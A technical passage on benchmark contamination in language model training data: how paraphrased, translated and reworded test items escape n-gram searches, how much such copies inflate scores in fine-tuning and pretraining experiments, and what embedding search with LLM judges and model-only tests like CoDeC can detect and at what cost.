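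Checking the source also misses a question that the English page already paraphrased, and it can't help with a translation that someone else posted on the web. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), a study of Arabic text, describes the underlying problem: translation and paraphrase remove the overlap in wording but leave the connection in meaning.

### Training data that models have reworded

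Developers now have language models rewrite web pages to get more useful training text from the same material. If a page contains a test question, the rewritten version may keep the question but change its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues note that the web data for Olmo 3 contains relatively few such rephrasings. They expect semantic duplicates to be more common in companies' unpublished training data.

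An n-gram audit can make rewritten text look less contaminated than it is. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), models rewrote web text as mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. Per billion tokens, 841 documents in the source text shared a 10-gram with a benchmark, compared with an average of 735 in the rewritten text. The researchers concluded that rewriting had not increased contamination.

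But rewriting breaks up n-grams, so the number of matches could fall even if every test question remained in the text. The fall was also only 13%, which suggests that many matches came from phrases that the models had copied unchanged or would have written anyway. The researchers could have checked what happened to the questions by reading the rewritten versions of the flagged source pages. The same audit found 392 matching documents per billion tokens in Cosmopedia, a model-written corpus, and about 1,900 in REWIRE, a corpus of rewritten web text. These rates may depend more on how closely a model keeps to existing phrases than on how many test questions remain in its output.

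*CHIMERA* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar check, that contamination is unlikely to explain its model's gains. The paper compares its generated reasoning questions with GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For each training question, it takes the highest Jaccard similarity to any test question, then averages the results. The average was zero for 13-grams on both benchmarks. For 8-grams, it was zero on GPQA Diamond and 0.000008 on Humanity's Last Exam.

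A score of exactly zero rules out shared n-grams of that length, but not paraphrases. The reworded MMLU questions that Yang and colleagues wrote share no 10-grams with the originals, and therefore no 13-grams. A training set made entirely of those questions would also score zero for 13-grams on this check.

*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on textbooks written by models, flags any document that shares a single 13-gram with a test item, counting each Chinese character as half a word. It warns that this filter doesn't rule out paraphrased copies. It also calls the resulting counts upper bounds on leaked test items because some matches are only partial. But they are upper bounds only for copies with a matching 13-gram. An unknown number of paraphrases without one could make the true total higher.

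For rewritten web pages, developers can again search the source text first. They can't do this for exercises a model writes from memory, as may have happened with CodeAlpaca, because there is no source page.

### Kinds of copy and kinds of search

The table below combines these experiments with the earlier results and the altered copies of the baker item. "Measured" means researchers ran that kind of search on such copies. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the search works or from the baker example. "Missed" means the search finds such copies rarely or never.

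| Kind of copy | Exact n-grams or strings | Stemming or lemmatisation | Tolerance for edits | Tolerance for similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | found (measured) | found (inferred) | found (inferred) | found (inferred) |
| Light alteration | some found (measured) | more found (inferred) | found in long passages (measured) | more found (measured) |
| Word-for-word synonyms | missed if changes are frequent (inferred) | the same (inferred) | some found, unless the search needs a long exact match first (inferred) | found up to about two changes in ten words (inferred) |
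| Number-swapped | some found with short n-grams (inferred) | more found if a placeholder replaces numerals (inferred) | some found (inferred) | some found (measured) |
| Paraphrase | missed (measured on selected copies) | missed (inferred) | missed (measured on rewritten documents) | mostly missed (inferred) |
| Translation | missed (measured) | missed (inferred) | missed (inferred) | missed (inferred) |
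| Different problem, same solution | mostly missed (measured for semantic duplicates as a whole) | mostly missed (inferred) | mostly missed (measured for semantic duplicates as a whole) | mostly missed (inferred) |

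## Do the missed paraphrases raise benchmark scores?

To test whether missed paraphrases raise scores, researchers train a model on altered copies of test items and compare its score with that of a model trained without them. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on the copies has raised scores in most of these experiments, sometimes by tens of points. Adding copies during pretraining, when a model first learns from general text, has had much smaller effects.

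### Training on a reworded test

In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and CodeLlama, on the test sets they had reworded to escape n-gram searches. They then gave the models the original questions. These are the percentages correct for the versions with 13 billion parameters (CodeLlama for HumanEval and Llama 2 for the others):

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
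|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 28.7 | 36.0 |
| Reworded test | 85.9 | 95.3 | 81.1 |
| Translated test | 80.9 (Chinese) | not tested | 48.2 (C) |
| Original test | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Training on the reworded GSM8K test raised the smaller model's score by 93% as much as training on the original test did. The figure was about 70% for MMLU and HumanEval, and only 19% for the C programs.

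These figures are an upper limit on what paraphrases do in practice. The models were small, and their training data had a reworded copy of every test question. For MMLU, they went through that data 16 times. A real corpus has copies of only some of the questions, scattered among trillions of unrelated words. The experiment shows that a model can learn an answer from a paraphrase, but not how often this happens with real training data.

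### Memorising an item and learning its type

Yang and colleagues reworded whole tests, so they had no untouched questions for checking what the models had learned. A model trained on the paraphrase of the baker item may memorise the answer, and then get the original question right but the version with different numbers wrong. Or it may learn the steps and get both right. The benchmark score rises either way, but only a model that has learned the steps will do better on new problems.

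An experiment can separate the two effects by duplicating half of a benchmark and testing the model on both halves. Learning the type of problem helps with both, while memorising helps only with the half that the model has seen:

type effect = gain on unseen items

item effect = gain on seen items − gain on unseen items

If training raises the score by 15 points on the seen half and 11 on the unseen half, the item effect is 4 points.

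When researchers cannot retrain a model, they compare its scores on different wordings of the same questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test in which many models answer each question in its published form and in a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the published item should do better on that wording, while a model with the skill should do equally well on both. However, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording changes results in both directions, so a lower score on paraphrases may only mean that the model is sensitive to wording. The test is also unsuited to detecting the paraphrased copies that text search misses, because a model that learned an answer from one might do equally well on both wordings and so appear uncontaminated.

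### Duplicating half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues used the split design on Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on exact copies or semantic duplicates they generated from half of each benchmark. As a control, they tested it on a related benchmark for each: TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each benchmark has one baseline score for both halves.

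| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** none | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| **MBPP:** none | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
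| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Paraphrases with shuffled clues and new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects. A program builds each story from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity. For the duplicates, the researchers generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that don't affect the solution. The model learned how to solve this kind of mystery, so accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves and the item effect was close to zero, even for exact copies.

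Part of that skill came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries and wrote the step-by-step solutions in the training data. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead, accuracy reached only about 82%. The gain therefore depends on the quality of the solutions as well as on the duplicated stories.

On MBPP, exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on seen items and 2.4 on unseen ones, which suggests memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on seen items and 7.2 on unseen ones. However, each half of the test set is small and each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between the 7.2-point and 2.4-point gains could be due to chance. The semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than they raised the MBPP score. They contained alternative solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 with a comment above each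 line of code, which may just be good material for learning Python.

Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic. Paraphrasing the puzzles while also shuffling the clues and replacing the categories (colours with shapes, for example) lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the three changes together made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. The baseline is also compromised because the model's earlier training data contained exact copies of about half the puzzles, so the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" ones. The Olmo 3 data likewise contains semantic duplicates of every MBPP task. Only MuSR had no known duplicates in the data the researchers searched.

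Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalisation" if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MuSR fits this description best, but the evidence that its gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test is far too hard for the model to reveal a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge is a poor match for ZebraLogic because it consists of science questions. On MBPP, where the control was closely related and the model scored well above chance, the gain did carry over.

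The comparison with similar texts also has a weakness. The non-duplicate training texts closest to the test items by embedding similarity gave no substantial gain. But the closest texts to the MuSR items had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none was a MuSR-style mystery. The result shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but leaves open whether newly written murder mysteries, based on none of the test items, would have helped as much as the duplicates did.

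### Duplicates at an estimated natural rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates their effect, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary training data. They first estimated how common duplicates are. For a typical MBPP task, about 40% of the matches they sampled from the most similar 0.1% of training texts were semantic duplicates, which implies about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training texts.

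They applied this rate to MuSR. The training set had 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and they replaced 500 of these with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A second version had four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a third had no duplicates. They trained three base models, meaning models without any fine-tuning, on each version. After ten passes through the data, the percentages correct were:

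| Model | Half | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points over clean training in all three models. Each difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037 for Olmo 3, p < 0.001 for Qwen3 and p = 0.009 for Qwen3.5).

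We can also calculate the item effect from the table, using the clean model as the baseline for each half. For semantic duplicates it is 5.5 points in Olmo 3, 3.3 in Qwen3 and 3.9 in Qwen3.5. For exact copies it is between 23 and 32 points. Both kinds of training data raised scores on the seen items, but the models mostly memorised the exact copies and mostly learned the type of problem from the semantic duplicates.

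Calling this rate "natural" needs some qualification. It comes from short Python exercises, which are among the most common tasks in any programming course, and the researchers applied it to a murder mystery benchmark for which they had found no natural duplicates. The rate of 4 in 10,000 is also per test item, and all 125 mysteries had duplicates, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. Over ten passes, the model trained on four versions of each mystery, which amounts to 40 exposures to each mystery.

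The Olmo 3 result is the least certain. After five passes, the model trained with duplicates scored slightly lower on unseen items than the clean model (56.5% against 57.4%). About half of the later gap came from the clean model's score falling to 51.0%. In Qwen3.5, the gap was already 12.6 points after five passes.

### Memory for wording and memory for meaning

Research on memorisation helps to explain why exact copies and semantic duplicates have different effects. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial 100-token passages in 100 books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one pass. Each passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. The researchers then measured how well the model's predictions distinguished the planted passages from similar passages that were not in the training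 data. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a planted passage is ranked as more likely to have been in the training data than an unplanted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each altered copy lowered it to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. A passage planted once had an AUC of 0.59, so even copies with a third of their tokens replaced strengthened the model's memory of the original. The researchers call this mosaic memory, because the model pieces a text together from overlapping fragments.

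The latest version of this work, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), covers four other models and expresses the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact one. A value of 0.5 means that two altered copies add as much to memorisation as one exact copy. The researchers also had language models paraphrase the passages, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording. These are the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

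| Altered copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A fluent paraphrase added less than a copy with 15 tokens of nonsense in it. The more of the original wording a paraphrase kept, the more it added. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token runs with the original, Mistral's about 16 and Llama's about 8. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation is mainly "syntactic rather than semantic", meaning it depends much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. They add that the balance may differ in larger models trained from scratch, since theirs were small and already pretrained before the experiment.

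This finding can be reconciled with the jump from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K because the experiments measure different things. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model recognises a particular string of words, whereas a benchmark tests whether it gives the right answer. A model can learn from a paraphrase which meat goes into a Reuben sandwich without recognising MMLU's wording of the question. The small item effect of semantic duplicates on MuSR fits the mosaic-memory results well, because those duplicates were the same stories in new words.

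The finding is partly reassuring because text search also depends on shared wording, so the copies that most strengthen a model's memory of a test item are the ones a search is most likely to find. If 10 of 100 tokens change at random, about 40 of the 93 8-grams survive on average, and a rule that accepts any matching 8-gram would almost certainly find the copy. PaLM's rule would miss it because it requires 70% of the 8-grams to match, even though such a copy strengthens the model's memory more than half as much as an exact one.

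Shilov and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from SlimPajama, a deduplicated web corpus. For passages that occur there about 1,000 times, they estimate that thousands of altered copies share no 20-gram with the original, yet each has at least 0.2 times the effect of an exact copy. Some of these copies come from Wikipedia articles on French communes that all follow one template. But they chose passages that were already highly repetitive, and few test questions are likely to have so many near-copies.

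### Copies in pretraining data

The fine-tuning experiments put the copies at the end of training, leaving the model little chance to forget them. In the *Hubble* project, researchers instead planted test items in the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each item appeared 0 to 256 times. For some of the models, they used GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrases of MMLU questions.

The models trained on these paraphrases could not answer the original MMLU questions. This is surprising, because paraphrases of the same benchmark raised the score by 31 points in the Llama 2 experiment. The results probably differ because the Llama 2 models went through the reworded questions 16 times with no other data in between, while all the planted texts together made up less than 0.1% of the *Hubble* data.

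Paraphrased biographies had a different effect, showing that pretraining on paraphrases can teach facts. After the researchers planted reworded profiles of invented people, the models could supply details such as a person's university. When a profile had many versions, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled details better from the name alone after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. The biographies may be easier to learn from than multiple-choice questions because they state their facts directly, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

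Even exact copies taught these models little beyond the copied items. A single copy raised accuracy on planted questions from PopQA (trivia), HellaSwag and PIQA. Scores on unplanted questions mostly stayed the same, but they fell on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. When the researchers planted WinoGrande items in multiple-choice form and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, more copies made the models less accurate. In terms of the split design, pretraining on exact copies produced an item effect and almost no type effect, whereas fine-tuning on MuSR duplicates produced mostly a type effect.

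Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, measured how fast the advantage fades. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, into which they inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers. At the end of training, the advantage was about one percentage point on questions that had appeared four times and 19 points on those that had appeared 144 times. The model had forgotten much of what it learned from the earlier copies. In *Hubble*, inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had no measurable effect.

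Together these results suggest that a few paraphrases of a question, scattered through a pretraining corpus, have little effect on the score on that question. It is uncertain whether this holds for today's leading models. The 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* models memorised texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones, and leading models are much larger still. But their corpora are also larger, which should reduce the effect, since the same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Reworded items in fine-tuning data are a greater concern because they come late in training and are often repeated.

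### Contamination or ordinary learning?

Researchers agree that a model has an unfair advantage if it has memorised the answer to a test item, but they disagree about the type effect. Spiesberger and colleagues treat it as a distortion, because people read a score on a reasoning benchmark as a sign of general reasoning, and practice on near-copies can raise the score without improving anything else. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) goes further and counts a benchmark as compromised if the model was trained on "semantically neighboring information" that points to the right answer, even if developers removed every original question.

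The opposing argument is that a model that gets better at the unseen mysteries has generalised from practice, as developers intend, because a retold mystery from the seen half doesn't duplicate any in the unseen half. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran an experiment of this kind, replacing 0.09% of their pretraining data with generated school mathematics problems. The model became much better at new problems of the same kind, including some that needed slightly more steps than any it had trained on. They present this as an improvement in reasoning, not as contamination.

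In one experiment the practice problems came from a generator, and in the other they came from the test itself. That difference matters for judging whether a developer played fair, but it may not affect what the model learns. Researchers could test this directly by training one model on duplicates of MuSR items and another on the same number of fresh mysteries, with solutions by the same teacher. If both improved equally on unseen items, the type effect would not depend on duplication. The existing results suggest this, since training on exact copies of one half of MuSR raised scores on the other half by 21 points.

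Judging whether the gain is shallow requires tests that can show an improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark beside each target benchmark, one on which the model scores well above chance. Their evidence is mixed. Scores rose on HumanEval as well as MBPP, and rose modestly on TrueDetective in the Qwen3 model trained on duplicates.

The estimated effect of contamination depends on how that effect is defined. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) defines it as the whole gain over a clean model, whereas ConTAM compares groups of items within one model. For Qwen3 on the seen MuSR items, the whole gain is 13.2 points, of which the item effect accounts for 3.3. A filter that found every paraphrase of a test item would remove the source of those 3.3 points, but the model could still gain much of the rest from other problems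 of the same type.

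## What finds the paraphrases that text matching misses, and at what cost?

A language model can usually tell that two differently worded questions are the same problem, if someone shows it the pair. The difficulty is choosing which pairs to show it, because a thousand test items and a billion training texts make a trillion pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed a method with two stages, retrieval and judgement, which works as follows:

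1. An embedding model computes one embedding for each whole test item and each whole training text.
2. For each test item, a program computes the cosine similarity with every training text and keeps the k closest.
3. An LLM judge reads the test item beside each of those k texts and decides whether they are the same problem.

The baker paraphrase has one embedding for the whole text, so "two dozen" doesn't have to line up with "24" and the clauses can come in any order. But the number-swapped copy and other problems about selling leftover rolls will probably be close to the original too, so the judge has to separate them from the real paraphrase.

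### Why one similarity threshold is not enough

A cheaper method leaves out the judge and counts every pair above a similarity threshold as a copy. Yang and colleagues tried both methods on the sets of 200 question pairs on which a 10-gram search had scored zero for reworded and translated copies. These are the F1 scores, with a threshold of 0.5 for the MMLU subjects and 0.6 for HumanEval:

| Copies | English embeddings | Multilingual embeddings | Embeddings and judge |
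|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, reworded | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Algebra, in Chinese | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, reworded | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, reworded | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| HumanEval, reworded Python | 0.938 | not tested | 0.995 |
| HumanEval, in C | 0.774 | not tested | 0.974 |

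Embeddings alone did slightly better than the judge on reworded algebra and sociology questions. The judge made no false matches on the MMLU pairs, so its score of 0.940 in sociology means it missed about 11 of the 100 copies. The judge was more consistent, never scoring below 0.94, while the embeddings ranged from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the multilingual embeddings failed on reworded history questions but not on translated ones.

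The right threshold also depends on the subject. Unrelated algebra questions have similar embeddings, presumably because they share a small vocabulary and a fixed format, while sociology questions are more varied. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suits algebra but misses reworded sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 produces many false matches in algebra.

A threshold can be unreliable even within one subject. Xin, who studied only mathematics problems, set a target of 90% precision before seeing any labels, but none of the five thresholds tried, from 0.80 to 0.98, reached it. Each rule also removed pairs with heavy n-gram overlap, which caused some of the false positives. Subtracting those pairs from the published figures leaves the matches that the embeddings added. At a threshold of 0.95, about 97% of these added matches were real copies in one group of labelled pairs,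 but only about 33% were in the other. Both figures are rough because the samples were small.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the share of semantic duplicates changes with cosine similarity, using about 128,000 judged pairs from the closest 0.1% of training texts. Fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates below a similarity of about 0.35. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8, so 15% to 40% of even the most similar pairs were not duplicates. For ZebraLogic, most of the close matches that were not exact copies were much easier puzzles of the same type.

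These figures don't carry over to other studies. In Xin's data, a threshold of 0.80 gave a precision of 16% at best. Spiesberger and colleagues used a much larger embedding model and also counted different problems with the same algorithm as duplicates. Either difference could change what a cosine of 0.8 means, so developers have to calibrate the threshold for their own embedding model, data and definition of a duplicate.

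### What the judge gets wrong

Spiesberger and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and compared its verdicts with their own labels. They gave it about 20 pairs of each type, ten times each. The table shows how often it called a pair a duplicate:

| Relationship, according to the researchers | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem in other words | 100% | 96.5% |
| Test item is a special case of the training problem | 69.6% | 83.5% |
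| Training problem covers only part of the test item | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Unrelated problems | 0% | 4.5% |

The first two types are duplicates under their definition, and the other two are not. The judge recognised nearly all the paraphrases and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any type of non-duplicate. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces special cases, but that is only seven of 23 pairs.

The judge's instructions determine what it counts as a match. For MBPP, the judge had to decide whether the training text poses the same task or a harder one that includes it. For CodeForces, a "shared key insight or trick" also counted, which goes far beyond paraphrase. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models for robots and other devices, describes a stricter rule. A training sample counts as contaminated only if it matches the test item both in meaning and in what the question tests, so related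 problems written independently don't count.

The 98% precision of Xin's rule with a judge excludes pairs the reviewers could not decide on. If those count as errors, precision falls to 94% in one group and 81% in the other, which is below Xin's target.

A smaller model can do the judging with less compute. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the larger judge's verdicts. On new pairs, the small models found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces duplicates, with a precision of about 97%. However, a quarter of those pairs were duplicates, a far higher share than in a real corpus, and the test treated the larger judge's verdicts as correct even when they were wrong.

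### What the search costs

Most of the computation in searching a large corpus goes into creating the embeddings. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 AI processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text. The text included all of Olmo 3's final tuning data but only 1% of its pretraining mix.

The 1% sample made up nearly all of the 260 gigabytes, so the full mix of about six trillion tokens would be roughly 25 terabytes. Embedding the full mix with the same model would take about 190 days on eight H100s, or 37,000 processor-hours, if the time grows in proportion to the text. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per processor-hour, that would cost about $90,000. A large developer could afford this, and with 800 processors it would take two days.

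The table compares this estimate with the published speeds of two text-search tools, scaled up or down to 25 terabytes in the same way:

| Method | Published run | Estimate for 25 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for benchmark n-grams (Ai2's Decon) | 30 gigabytes in about 3 minutes | 41 hours |
| Full-text index (*Infini-gram mini*) | 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine | 27 days |
| Embeddings | 260 gigabytes in 2 days on eight H100s | 190 days |

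The runs used different hardware, so the comparison is approximate, but embedding the text would take about a hundred times as long as scanning it for n-grams and would need expensive processors. Developers can run an n-gram scan over all their training data. *K2-Horizon* reports doing this with a modified version of Decon, which found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. Xin's embedding model had 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the one Spiesberger and colleagues used. A smaller model would narrow the gap in speed, but it may also rank paraphrases less well.

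Embeddings also need much more storage than an FM-index. If each embedding consists of 4,096 two-byte numbers, the embeddings for the sample's roughly 350 million texts take up 2.9 terabytes, about 11 times as much as the text itself. An FM-index takes up less than half as much as the text. Developers can save this space by comparing each embedding with the current benchmarks and then deleting it, but they have to embed the whole corpus again for the next benchmark.

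The number of verdicts needed depends on the size of the benchmark and doesn't grow with the corpus. With up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets, the 468 CodeForces problems require up to 234,000 verdicts, and the 14,042 questions in MMLU would require up to about seven million. But a larger corpus contains more unrelated texts that are close to a test item, and these can push real copies out of the top 100.

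### Why the true number of paraphrases is unknown

A judge can't recognise a copy that the retrieval stage never gave it. The recall of the whole method is therefore

overall recall = share of copies retrieved × share of retrieved copies accepted

If the embeddings retrieve 60% of the copies in a corpus and the judge accepts 98% of those, overall recall is 59%, but a study that checks only the retrieved pairs will report 98%. Xin's figure of 98% also covers only retrieved pairs, which the paper makes clear by calling it "candidate-frame recall".

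The number of retrieved texts also limits recall, as the CodeForces results showed. For CodeAlpaca and FLAN, Yang and colleagues gave the judge only the closest text for each test item, so they may have missed many copies.

Checking a random sample of the remaining texts would not reveal how many copies the embeddings ranked too low. If one in a million of the 350 million texts were such a copy, the search would have missed 350 copies of one test item. A random sample of 10,000 texts would probably contain none of them, and any it did contain would be hard to distinguish from the judge's false matches. Researchers can plant known paraphrases and count how many the search retrieves, but this measures recall only for paraphrases like the planted ones. So nobody knows how many paraphrases of a benchmark a large corpus contains.

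### Cheaper ways to choose candidates

Developers can save money by using embeddings only where the data is small. *IronLLM* searched the pretraining corpus with weighted 5-grams and the fine-tuning data with embeddings. Embedding pairs with a similarity above 0.8 went to an LLM judge and then to human reviewers. Limiting embeddings to the fine-tuning data makes sense if copies late in training affect scores the most, but it leaves most paraphrases in the pretraining corpus undetected.

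NVIDIA's pipeline for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also covers only the later stages of training. It proposes candidates with two simple similarity measures, chosen for high recall, and uses an LLM judge to verify each one.

Text search can also be used to find candidates for review. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks for models that work in a computer's command line. The researchers searched for shared 8-grams and for the benchmark tasks with the most similar vocabulary, giving rare words more weight. A review of the meaning of the resulting 190 pairs found no contamination. This is stronger evidence than an n-gram search alone would give, because the vocabulary search can find pairs that share no long phrase. But the searches could still have missed a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

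*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses a web search engine to find candidate pages and LLM judges to decide whether they contain the question. This method was significantly more accurate than looking up the exact question with infini-gram. However, the comparison favours the search engine because it tested whether a question exists online, and infini-gram covers only certain corpora. A page on today's web may also be missing from a given model's training data.

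*Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating training data, describes a toolkit that offers phrase matching, n-gram matching and embedding search in the same Elasticsearch database. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, phrase matching gave a contamination score of zero, while embedding search with a threshold of 0.85 gave 0.009. The extra matches could be paraphrases or different questions on the same topic, and the check did not use a judge to tell them apart.

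For a large corpus, the obvious approach is to run a ranked keyword search such as BM25, or a soft search, and pass the results to a judge. In the experiment by Yoneda and colleagues, both searches usually ranked the original document first when given a rewritten sentence from it, and neither needs to run a large embedding model over the corpus. No published study appears to have measured how many paraphrased test items such a search would pass to a judge. Xin found far fewer copies with heavy n-gram overlap than with embeddings, but this doesn't show how well a keyword search would do, because requiring heavy overlap is much stricter than always returning the best 100 documents.

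### Tests that need only the model

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model itself. One test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a random order, as it may if it trained on the benchmark's file. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that this test detects only the file as a whole, and can't detect paraphrases or questions that entered the corpus one at a time.

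Other tests use a model's predictions to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. Braun notes that these tests perform close to chance on large pretraining corpora when the texts inside and outside the training data are of the same kind. Some published results look better because the outside texts are newer, so a classifier can separate the two groups by topic and style without using the model.

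Braun tried to detect contamination from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. He trained a simple classifier to separate suspect items from comparable ones and corrected for differences in their wording. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after allowing for the uncertainty of the correction. The method found no contamination even in models that researchers had contaminated on purpose.

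Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, show that comparing scores on original and reworded questions can be misleading when a model is sensitive to wording. They gave a Llama 2 model 1,000 addition problems in seven wordings, then fine-tuned it on some of them. For numbers of certain lengths, the model did better on new problems in an easy wording than on problems from its training data in a hard one.

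The test that responds most clearly to paraphrases is CoDeC, or Contamination Detection via Context. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that a model usually predicts a text better after reading another example from the same dataset. If it has already learned the dataset, the example adds little and may disturb what it has memorised. CoDeC measures how often the example makes the prediction worse:

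score = number of items with Δ < 0 / number of items

Here Δ is the model's average log-probability for the item's tokens with the example, minus the average without it. If confidence falls on 85 of 100 items, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

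The score separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly (AUC 99.9%). Part of that separation may reflect differences in the kind of text, since the seen datasets were parts of training corpora and the unseen ones included benchmarks and news. A second experiment avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on a dataset and comparing its score before and after, and the score rose above 90% every time.

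Fine-tuning on altered versions of MMLU questions also raised the CoDeC score for the originals, so CoDeC can detect contamination that a text search would miss. But fine-tuning on some MMLU questions raised the score for others that the model had never seen. A high score may therefore come from training on paraphrases of the test or on similar questions, and Zawalski and colleagues state that it doesn't prove the dataset was in the training corpus. NVIDIA uses CoDeC for Nemotron 3.5 alongside a search of the training data, which lets staff read the matching texts.
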